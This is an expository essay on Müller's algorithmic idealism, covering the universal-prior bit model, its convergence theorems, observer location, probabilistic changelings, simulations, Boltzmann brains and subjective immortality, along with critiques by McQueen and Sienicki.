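The first postulate introduces the self states, a countably infinite set of patterns. A self state is everything that someone is at one moment, including memories they can't recall. Whatever is true of that person at that moment, including their past and future, depends only on this pattern. A self state need not be conscious, since a patient under anaesthetic is in one too. Self states also have no location. If two brains in distant galaxies had the same pattern, there would be only one self state, and it would make no sense to ask which of the two brains it was.

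According to the second postulate, a person in self state x moves randomly to another self state y next, with the probability that a universal method of induction would assign to y given x. "Next" refers to the order of the person's own states, not to clock time. This probability is not a belief, since the anaesthetised patient believes nothing but still has some chance of waking up in their next state.

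In the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, Sienicki describes the postulates as a framework that different mathematical models could implement. The best-developed of these is the bit model, which Müller published in 2020. Its self states are the finite binary strings. An observer in state x moves to x1 with probability P(1|x) and otherwise to x0, where P is the normalised universal prior. There is no last state, and every earlier state is a prefix of the current one, so the observer never forgets anything.

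In Solomonoff's theory, an agent uses P to estimate the probabilities of some measure μ, and the estimate can be wrong. In the bit model, P can't be wrong because there is no μ to estimate. The model instead has to explain why observers seem to live in a world with laws.

### Why a prediction must hold for every machine

P depends on the choice of universal machine. The bit model uses the whole set of priors, one for each machine, because choosing a single machine would assume that nature has a preferred programming language and a preferred way of writing self states as strings, and Müller finds no grounds for either. A statement counts as a prediction only if it is true under every prior in the set.

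This also removes the dependence on the code. Suppose we swap 0 and 1 in the description of every self state. A single prior may then give different probabilities, because its machine may be more likely to output zeros. But for every universal machine U there is another, V, that runs U and inverts each bit of its output. V is universal too, since it can simulate any machine T by having U simulate T with its output inverted. The swap therefore turns the prior of U into that of V and leaves the set of priors unchanged. Müller proves the same for every computable recoding that a program can undo and that keeps the order in which the bits arrive.

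Müller presents this as a third level of indeterminism. Newtonian mechanics determines the outcome of an experiment, quantum theory only its probability, and the bit model only a set of probability distributions. He imagines a dialogue in which a physicist who accepts quantum theory complains that a set of distributions predicts nothing, much as a Newtonian had complained about probabilities.

The loss is larger at the third level, because the right choice of machine can give the next bit after any single state almost any probability. The bit model therefore does not determine the patient's chance of waking up in the simulation. It can support claims about the long run if the machine stays fixed. *Realism about the external world* adds a rule of thumb that futures are more likely if they are more compressible given the present state.

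### Convergence to a computable law

Solomonoff's theorem applies to bits that come from a computable measure μ, whereas in the bit model they come from P. Müller proved a counterpart for this case. For every computable measure μ, the probability under P that the difference between P(1|x) and μ(1|x) tends to zero is at least

2^(−K(μ)).

For the proof, let S be the set of infinite sequences along which P's predictions converge to μ's. Solomonoff's theorem holds for P as well as for M, so S has probability 1 under μ.

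We still need a lower bound on the probability of S under P. Take any list of strings, none of which is the beginning of another, such that every sequence in S begins with one of them. The probabilities of these strings under μ total 1. By dominance, P gives each string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its probability under μ, so the total under P is at least 2^(−K(μ)). The probability of S under P is the greatest lower bound of the totals under P over all such lists, so it is also at least 2^(−K(μ)).

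If μ has a 10-bit program, the chance of convergence to μ is at least 1 in 1,024, but this lower bound falls to about 1 in 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

### Why this looks like living in a world

Suppose an observer's chances converge to those of a measure μ with a short program. A machine running this program reads random bits, works on them in its memory, and occasionally prints the observer's next bit. Nobody can calculate P, but someone who understood the program could model the machine's memory and use the model to predict what comes next. Müller argues that people do something similar when they infer from the signals in their eyes that a tiger is approaching. They model a larger process that includes their own state as a small part, and they call that process the external world.

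Such a process resembles the physical world in that it follows fixed rules, is partly random, and can be traced back to a simple starting state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. Its rules can be simple even if the observations are not, as with flips of a fair coin. The process need not look like a computer, because a grid of interacting cells could produce the same measure. The theory also doesn't require a computer to be running anywhere, and Müller calls the computations convenient fictions.

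The resemblance is quite general, since almost any short program starts in a simple state and follows fixed rules. The theorem doesn't predict space, particles or the laws of quantum theory. Sienicki calls it premature to say without qualification that algorithmic idealism has proved that the physical world we observe emerges.

### Why the bound does not rank worlds

*Realism about the external world* uses the theorem to conclude that simpler worlds are more likely. But 2^(−K(μ)) is only a lower bound on a world's probability, so a world with a smaller bound can be just as probable.

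One coin is fair. Another has a bias that varies in some complicated way between 0.1 and 0.9 for the first thousand tosses and is fair from then on. The second coin may need a program of thousands of bits, so its lower bound is far smaller. But after a thousand tosses the predictions for the two coins are identical, so P converges to the second coin's predictions on exactly the sequences where it converges to the first coin's. Both kinds of convergence therefore have the same probability.

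A weaker statement is true whichever universal machine we use. P can't converge both to a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/2 and to one that shows 1 with probability 1/3, so the probabilities of converging to coins with different fixed biases total at most 1. At most 99 of these coins can therefore have a probability above 1% each, and all the others must be improbable.

But the choice of machine determines which coins are probable. As with the machine that favoured a chosen next bit, for any computable bias, however complicated, we can build a universal machine that prints tosses of a coin with that bias unless its first ten random bits are all 0. Under this machine's prior, the observer's chances converge to that coin's with probability at least 1,023/1,024. Müller requires predictions to hold for every machine, so the theory can't predict that one particular world is more likely than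 another.

Müller also doesn't know whether P converges to some computable measure with probability one. Adding the lower bounds for all computable measures doesn't settle this, because they need not add up to 1. He suggests that the observer's bits might always be typical of some computable measure, which is a weaker claim. As Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample showed, typical bits do not guarantee convergence.

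Forgetting might make convergence more likely. If an observer who lost most of their memory restarted the process, each restart would be another chance to converge. If each restart had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of converging, the probability of failing 10,000 times in a row would be about 1 in 22,000. But this argument needs a version of the theory that allows forgetting, which the bit model doesn't. For the rest of the 2020 paper, Müller assumes that convergence happens.

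### A friend in the same world

Suppose Alice's states behave as if she lived in a computable world, and this world contains someone she calls Bob. The laws of her world give chances for what will happen to Bob's brain. By the second postulate, however, Bob's next state depends only on his present state, and P gives the chances of each possible next state. Ordinary physics has only one set of chances, but algorithmic idealism has two, so any agreement between them has to be proved.

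Müller's second theorem supplies one under two conditions. They concern the read-out function, the computable rule that picks Bob's state out of the state of Alice's world:

- At each step, Bob's state either stays the same or gains one bit, so he never forgets anything.
- With probability one, his state always grows again later.

If both conditions hold, the difference between Bob's own chances and those Alice's world assigns him tends to zero as his state grows. This happens with probability one under the laws of Alice's world.

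The proof shows that the measure on Bob's states is computable, so P's predictions converge to it by Solomonoff's theorem. A program can estimate the probability that Bob's state will begin with a string x by running Alice's world on all possible random inputs and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to x. At any time, some inputs haven't yet produced enough of Bob's bits to show whether they lead to x. The second condition ensures that the total probability of these inputs shrinks to zero, so the program can compute the probability of x to any desired accuracy.

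If the laws of Alice's world make it almost certain that she will see Bob watch the sunrise tomorrow, then Bob is almost certain to see it too, as long as his state is long enough. While his state is still simple, his chance of seeing the sunrise can differ widely from Alice's chance of seeing him watch it.

The theorem doesn't require Bob to have a mind. Müller's examples include a video camera that films Times Square and stores every picture on a hard disk. The camera fits the conditions better than a person does because its record only grows, while people forget things and die.

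In one of Müller's examples, a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob. In most possible futures of Alice's world, the read-out function then produces no further states for Bob. The probabilities her world gives for his next state therefore sum to less than one, which makes them only a semimeasure, and the theorem no longer applies. But under the second postulate, Bob always has a next state. In the bit model, he would survive from his own point of view with all his memories, though Müller thinks this is probably an artefact of leaving out forgetting. He speculates that Bob might instead lose most of his memory and start again, but leaves the question to a future version of the theory.

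### The cost of finding the observer

In both theorems, K(μ) covers more than the laws of physics. A program that generates Bob's states has to generate his world and find him in it, so K(μ) is at most about the length of the laws plus the length of the read-out function. Müller writes in a footnote that both the world and one's place in it have to be simple.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the laws take 500 bits and the rule for turning a brain into a string takes 1,000. Picking one planet out of 10^24 takes about 80 more bits, and picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33, for a total of 1,613. By the usual bound, the squared differences between Bob's own chances and those in Alice's world then have an expected total of at most 559, of which the 113 bits for the planet and the person account for about 39. On average, the two sets of chances therefore differ by more than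 0.1 at no more than about 56,000 steps, compared with the 8 million steps a camera takes to record one megabyte.

The address also stops large worlds from gaining weight through size alone. If a world has twice as many inhabitants, a typical inhabitant's address needs one more bit, which halves the weight of each and leaves their total weight the same.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter's 2010 paper, is mainly about the information needed to locate an observer. A very short program can print all finite strings, so its output includes everything that anyone will ever observe. It is useless as a theory because it doesn't specify where in the output an observer's observations are. Hutter therefore requires a complete theory to include a second program, which extracts the observer's observations from the world, and prefers the theory whose two programs have the smallest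 total length. For a typical record of a million bits, the second program would have to be about a million bits long if the first one prints all strings. If deterministic laws of 500 bits produce the same record and the second program takes 1,113 bits, the total is only 1,613 bits, so Hutter's criterion strongly favors the deterministic theory.

In online discussions, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a related idea called UDASSA. The name combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", according to which people should reason as if their present moment were drawn at random from all possible moments of experience. The weight of a moment is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print its description. Such a program may again consist of a world and a rule for finding the moment in it.

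In UDASSA, the description of each moment must specify its time as well as its place, and picking one moment out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. In the bit model, one read-out function follows an observer through all their states, so the observer's address is specified only once. UDASSA assigns weights to moments but has no law for passing from one moment to the next. Müller's second postulate supplies one. Unlike UDASSA and Müller, Hutter starts from a world and adds the observer's address to the theory of that world. For Müller, the world and the address are both parts of a description that happens to predict the observer's states.

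### Whether simplicity is assumed

A sceptic can object that algorithmic idealism derives simple laws only because it assumes simplicity, since the universal prior favours short programs by definition. If the second postulate instead made every new bit a fair coin toss, the probabilities of the observer's future states would still follow a simple computable measure, but nothing in it would resemble a world.

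Müller gives two reasons for choosing the universal prior. First, it uses only structure that mathematics already provides. He compares drawing a string from mathematics to drawing a ball from an urn, where the balls within easy reach come out more often. Drawing a string means describing it, and the first million binary digits of π are easier to describe than the results of a thousand coin tosses. Second, universal induction would agree with physics wherever data are plentiful, as long as the laws of physics are computable. Müller proposes extending this successful method to cases that physics doesn't cover.

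The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Sterkenburg showed that the link between short descriptions and high probability depends partly on how we write the definition of the prior. This also softens the objection, because Müller relies only on the fact that all universal priors give positive weight to every computable measure, and both theorems require only this property. The second reason supports induction as a method of prediction for people who already live in a lawful world, but it does not follow that induction is a law of nature.

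The objection that the theory replaces one unexplained law with another therefore seems right. Still, the new law mentions neither a world nor other people, and something like both follows from it by the theorems. Physicists who start from the laws of physics also have to leave their starting point unexplained.

### What the chances are chances of

McQueen, the realist in *Realism about the external world*, argues that the second postulate isn't well defined. It gives the chance that "you" will pass from x to y, but the theory contains only self states, so it's unclear what passes between them. McQueen considers two answers, which correspond to two theories of the self discussed by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

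The first answer is that selves exist in addition to self states and jump from one to another, as a soul might move between bodies. A friend could then make an improbable jump mid-conversation and leave behind a state that nobody occupied. Splitting a brain and putting each half into a new body would raise the same problem. If the original person had about a 0.5 chance of continuing as each half, the self would end up in one of them, and nobody could find out which half was empty.

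On the second answer, a self is only a bundle of suitably connected states. For Parfit, the connections come partly from continuity in space and time, which binary strings don't have. Memory and content don't pick out a unique chain either, because the state of reading a sentence could be followed by a state of reading the next sentence, reading the same one again, or throwing the paper away. Defining a self as the chain of the most probable transitions would mean that nobody could ever experience anything improbable, and the split brain would have no most probable continuation. The mathematician Rüdiger Schack raised a similar worry about the lack of a definition of agents much earlier, in FQxI's *Could Mind Forge the Universe?*

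Müller replies in *Realism about the external world* that the theory neither has nor needs fundamental selves. Suppose that a machine duplicates Alice, shows the two copies different things, and repeats this with every copy, for n rounds in total. At the end there are 2^n conscious people who all remember being Alice. No outside observer could discover which of them she "really" became, because there is no such fact. The probability of a final state y, given Alice's state x, is how strongly she should expect y before the first round. Some of the 2^n people will see results so untypical that they reject the theory, but Alice was unlikely to become one of them. Müller adds that physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

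The comparison with quantum theory is limited. Physicists can test quantum probabilities, whatever they mean, by repeating an experiment many times and publishing the frequencies. In the duplication case, every outcome occurs, so the public record is the same whatever chances the theory assigns. Alice's successors can check whether their own memories look typical. But for every possible set of memories there is a self state that has them, and calling some of these states unlikely relies on the chances whose meaning is in dispute.

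Müller agrees that the interpretation of the transition probabilities needs further work, and that algorithmic idealism can't yet appeal to experimental practice as quantum theory can. But he doesn't think the postulates have to change. He also describes the bit model as preliminary, because it assumes perfect memory mainly to suit the existing mathematics. He is working on a model that allows forgetting, which would require new proofs of both theorems.

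## Boltzmann brains, altered simulations and hidden parts of the state

Under Müller's second theorem, Bob's own chances and those in Alice's world converge only as Bob's state grows without limit. At any finite time, they can differ. If they differ widely, Bob is what Müller calls a *probabilistic changeling* for Alice (the 2020 paper used "probabilistic zombie").

### A state with too little information

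Suppose Bob is a camera that has recorded fifty 0s with its lens cap on, and Alice is about to take off the cap and point the camera at Times Square. In her world, the record will almost certainly soon contain 1s as well. But from the fifty 0s alone, universal induction on any ordinary machine gives another 0 a probability close to 1. By the second postulate, this is Bob's actual chance of receiving another 0. Alice sees a picture of Times Square arrive, even though Bob was very likely to keep receiving 0s.

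Bob's state contains too little information to single out Alice's world. With the invented figures from the previous section, generating her world and finding Bob in it takes a program of 1,613 bits. If a short program could compute this world from Bob's state, that program and a description of the state would together describe the world. Bob's state is fifty 0s, which take perhaps 20 bits to describe, so the program would have to contain nearly all of the other 1,593 bits. By Müller's conjecture about K(x) and K(μ), an observer is generally a changeling if their state is far simpler than the world's laws plus the observer's location.

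The longer record, with the picture in it, is a self state like any other, so Alice doesn't end up with an empty body. *Realism about the external world* distinguishes changelings from philosophers' zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. In Müller's rough description, Alice is left with a very unlikely instance of Bob, while the Bob she knew has "fallen out of the universe".

### An object that the simulated world can't explain

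Even when a person's state is long, their own chance of having an experience can differ greatly from the chance that an outside observer sees them have it. In Müller's example, a person lives in a computer simulation, and the operator places an object beside them that nothing in the simulated world can explain. Suppose the simulation has followed fixed rules for years. The person's state then contains a detailed record of a lawful world but no information about the operator. Induction from this state predicts that the laws will continue to hold, so the person's own chance of finding the object is tiny. But the operator has already decided to insert the object, and is almost certain to see the person find it.

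More years of the same record wouldn't help, for the same reason that a million coin tosses carried no information about a hidden key. A program that generates the operator's world as well as the simulation also fits the record, but it has to describe the outer world and find the computer in it. If this takes 100 more bits, the program has 2^(−100) times the weight of one that generates the simulation alone.

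The result may be different for the patient whose brain a company scans in 2048. The patient's state contains a lifetime of records from the outer world, and a program that generated only the simulation would have to include the whole scan. A program that also generated the outer world could be shorter, which would make an operator's interventions less improbable. In *Realism about the external world*, Müller therefore says that people should expect to wake up in some types of simulation but not in others.

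Müller separates *closed* simulations, which receive no outside data after they start, from *open* ones, in which operators intervene. If an operator intervenes regularly, the simulated person's record gradually accumulates evidence about the outer world. Under the conditions of the theorem, the person's own chances then converge to those in the operator's world. In a closed simulation, they converge to the chances given by the simulation's program.

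Müller draws a moral conclusion from this difference. He argues that running a closed simulation that contains suffering doesn't change what is likely to happen to anyone, because the program has the same mathematical properties whether or not anybody runs it. Running it is like watching a documentary about a war. An operator who interferes, however, does change what is likely to happen to the simulated person. This contrast assumes that the operator's choices are free, which Müller accepts for practical purposes without settling whether it is true. If they aren't free, the operator's whole world is as fixed as the closed simulation. Sienicki adds that a law describing how states follow one another can't establish that running or ending a simulation is harmless, because that also requires premises about consciousness, welfare and identity.

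### The Boltzmann brain problem

A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that random motions of matter assemble by chance, with memories of a life that never happened. Such accidents are extremely rare, but some cosmological models describe a universe that keeps fluctuating forever. In such a universe, random brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Carroll (2017) argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that the real problem comes from the brains that are locally identical to ordinary observers, who have no data that could rule out being one of these brains.

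Suppose the universe contains one ordinary Bob, who lives on a planet, and 10^90 random brains in the same state as his. People usually assume that Bob is one of these observers but doesn't know which. Under Adam Elga's principle of indifference, he should give each possibility the same probability, so he should be almost certain that he is a random brain and that his surroundings are about to dissolve into heat and chaos.

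This conclusion undermines itself. If Bob is a random brain, his memories of physics, including his evidence for the cosmological model, are accidents too. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable because "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", and recommends rejecting them for that reason.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that theories dominated by random brains are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. Suppose one theory implies that one observation in ten is as orderly as Bob's, while a theory dominated by random brains implies one in a billion (both figures are invented). If the theories start equally probable, a single orderly observation makes the first 100 million times as probable as the second. Page admits that calculating such figures for every serious theory is difficult and that the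 prior probabilities are subjective. The calculation also needs a probability distribution over observers, and Carroll argues that choosing a convenient one doesn't eliminate the matching brains.

The principle of indifference isn't part of physics either, as Jones and Müller (2024) argue in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*. Suppose a machine duplicates Freya and puts one copy in a blue room and the other in a green one. Classical physics describes everything that happens but gives no probability that she will see blue. As with Alice's copies, repeating the experiment can't supply one either, so assigning 1/2 requires an added rule.

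That rule can give two people different probabilities for the same event. Suppose one result of a fair coin toss leads to two copies of Freya and the other to one, while her friend Wigner is never copied. Indifference gives Freya a probability of 2/3 for the first result, but Wigner's remains 1/2, though both will see the same coin. Jones and Müller point out that if these numbers were objective private chances, Freya and Wigner would be changelings for each other. Changelings are therefore not unique to algorithmic idealism.

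### Why Müller expects business as usual

Müller considers only the random brains that stay intact long enough to learn some more bits. The argument that Bob should still expect an ordinary future has four premises, which I separate here by what they depend on:

1. Bob and the random brains have the same state x, and the chances of what comes next depend only on x. This is the first postulate. It removes the question of whether Bob "is" the man on the planet or one of the brains, but he can still ask whether his next experience will be ordinary or chaotic.
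2. Universal induction gives those chances. This is the second postulate.
3. A fairly short program generates the planet and finds Bob on it, and x is a typical result of that program. This is an assumption about the world, which a realist can share.
4. Any program that follows a random brain either gives x a tiny probability or has to contain a full description of x. This is a claim about programs, and it doesn't depend on the postulates.

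It follows that programs for random brains have little weight after x, so an ordinary continuation is much more probable.

To illustrate the last premise, suppose x has a million bits. The program for Bob's life on the planet has 1,613 bits and gives x a probability of 2^(−400,000), since much of what he records follows from the laws and the rest is chance. One kind of program for random brains searches the universe in a haphazard order and follows whatever chance record it finds. That record could be almost anything, so the probability that it is x is about 2^(−1,000,000). Even if this program is as short as the one for the planet, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^600,000.

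The number of brains makes no difference, because this probability depends on the fraction of chance records that match x. A larger universe contains more matching brains, but also more records of every other kind. The extra program length needed to find an observer therefore cancels the advantage of having more matching brains. *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability*, a forum post, expresses doubt about counting this extra length, because part of it grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, and Occam's razor doesn't usually count against theories with many stars. In universal induction, however, the extra length is unavoidable, because a program has to find the observer to print the observer's bits.

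Another kind of program searches specifically for a random brain in state x. It gives x probability 1, but it must contain a description of x. The program for the planet, together with the chance events in Bob's life, describes x in about 401,613 bits. A program that contains this description therefore starts with nearly the same weight as the planet hypothesis, although Müller treats the need to contain x as enough to make the brain a changeling.

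The main remaining difference is that the second program has to specify where x ends to switch from Bob's past to a brain's future. For a typical length of about a million bits, this takes at least about 20 bits, which reduces the program's weight to about a millionth of that of the planet's program. The code for the search reduces it further. The result of Lempp and colleagues about programs that print a given beginning and halt implies that this share tends to zero as the record grows. Like "grue", the hypothesis fits the whole past and changes at the present moment. Müller's conclusion therefore holds for long states and a fixed machine, but choosing the machine to suit x could reverse it.

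A realist who bases her beliefs on universal induction will make the same forecast. But if she is a random brain, she is about to see chaos, whatever she believes. Müller's postulates rule this out by making the forecast probabilities the actual chances of what she will see next. An onlooker beside one of the brains would still see it record chaos, so the brain is a changeling for that onlooker.

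Müller infers that cosmologists can't use an excess of Boltzmann brains as a reason to reject a model. This inference depends on the postulates, so Sienicki calls it a prediction of the theory rather than a solution to the problem for cosmology as a whole.

### Parts of the state that the observer can't access

McQueen's objection in *Realism about the external world* concerns the information in x that the observer isn't aware of. Müller's example is an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect's nervous system may contain enough information to predict the fall, even if the insect isn't aware of the edge.

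McQueen argues that the same could be true of a Boltzmann brain, whose outer layers might already carry traces of the heat around it. Induction from the complete state would then predict that the brain is about to disintegrate, just as it predicts the insect's fall. Müller could define the state to exclude such traces, but McQueen considers this ad hoc, and states with the traces would exist anyway.

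Müller replies that randomly assembled brains are almost uncorrelated with their surroundings. The entropy of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and it reaches that maximum only if neither carries information about the other. In almost all the ways chance could produce a brain in state x, the combined entropy of the brain and its surroundings is close to this maximum. If a brain contained a 30-bit description of its surroundings, for example, the description would be correct by chance in only about one brain in a billion. Müller accepts that if a brain's hidden part did carry substantial information about the chaos around it, chaos would be a likely next experience.

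The reply also includes a weaker argument, that chaotic observations are improbable because they have no description shorter than a full list. But the results of 100 fair coin tosses usually have no shorter description either, and some sequence of results is certain to occur. Müller concedes that this argument gives only the intuition. The technical question is whether one short program makes both the present state and its continuation typical.

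The entropy argument compares brains that share the complete state x, whereas Bob knows only part of his state. Let c be the part he can access and u the part he can't. To forecast an observation y, he has to average over the possible hidden parts:

Σ q(u|c) · P(y|c,u),

where the sum runs over all u, and q(u|c) is his probability for u given c. If he gives a 1% probability to hidden parts from which chaos follows with probability 0.9, and chaos is practically impossible otherwise, he should expect chaos with probability 0.9%.

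Algorithmic idealism supplies P but not q. If Bob chose q by counting the brains that contain c, he would be using the indifference reasoning again. By Müller's entropy argument, most random brains that match only c would have hidden parts full of noise, and it is unclear what induction from such states would predict. McQueen and Müller agree that the theory still needs to explain how agents should predict from the accessible part of their state alone.

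One option is to apply universal induction to c. If the accessible records form a single growing sequence with a computable measure, Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence to the correct probabilities given c. But these probabilities can stay far from Bob's own chances. Suppose that every night a random bit enters the hidden part of his state and determines what he sees the next morning. Once the pattern is established, his complete state makes each morning's observation almost certain, but his forecast from c will be 1/2 forever.

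Müller calls states like the insect's *surprisal* states, in which predictions from c are usually good but something in u occasionally has unexpected consequences. In a *deceiving* state, c supports very different conclusions than the complete state does, as it might for someone who lives in a simulation without knowing it. Both kinds help answer the complaint that a theory based on induction predicts a boring life, because an event can be almost certain given the complete state and still surprise the person it happens to.

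### Observers who come to an end

The meteorite with a 99% chance of hitting Bob creates a different mismatch. His state contains everything he knows about the meteorite, and until now that state may have been long enough for his chances to match those in Alice's world. But her world's chances for his next states add up to only 1%, so they form only a semimeasure and Müller's second theorem no longer applies.

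M still includes this semimeasure and can give it most of the weight, so the two sets of chances can agree closely before the impact. Someone could restore a full measure by extending the read-out function, for example by adding endless 0s after Bob's death or by switching to another person's brain. But there are many such extensions, none is the natural one, and each makes the program longer.

Suppose the shortest extension adds endless 0s and costs 10 bits, and ignore all other hypotheses. The original program then has 1,024 times the weight of the extended one, but only 1% of that weight belongs to futures in which Bob has a next state. That leaves 10.24 units for the original program and 1 unit for the extended one. After rescaling, Bob has about a 91% chance of seeing the meteorite miss. If his chance of survival in Alice's world were one in a million instead, he would have about a 99.9%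 chance of following the extension.

Müller calls this *subjective immortality*. Alice will probably see Bob die, but Bob always has a next state. The theory assumes this instead of deriving it. Its second postulate always provides a next state, and P redistributes the missing weight. If the theory used M and treated missing weight as the chance of having no next state, that chance would be about 99% for Bob in the first example. Even with P, the example gives no definite prediction about what follows an almost certain death, because a different universal machine could make another extension the shortest.

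States in the bit model only gain bits, so the model also can't compare these outcomes with the one Müller speculates about, in which Bob loses most of his memory and starts again. This possibility makes Müller doubt that the theory supports "quantum suicide", in which people stake their lives on a random event because they expect to experience only the outcomes they survive. Even if this worked for Bob, Alice would still have a 99% chance of losing him.

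Forgetting would also change the mathematics, because many different pasts could lead to the same state, and the probability of a history would no longer be the probability of a single string. According to Sienicki, a replacement would need a new set of states, a precise universal rule for moving between them, and counterparts of the theorems about convergence and a shared world. An observer who lost enough memory might become a changeling again, since the remaining state could be too simple to single out the world they had lived in.
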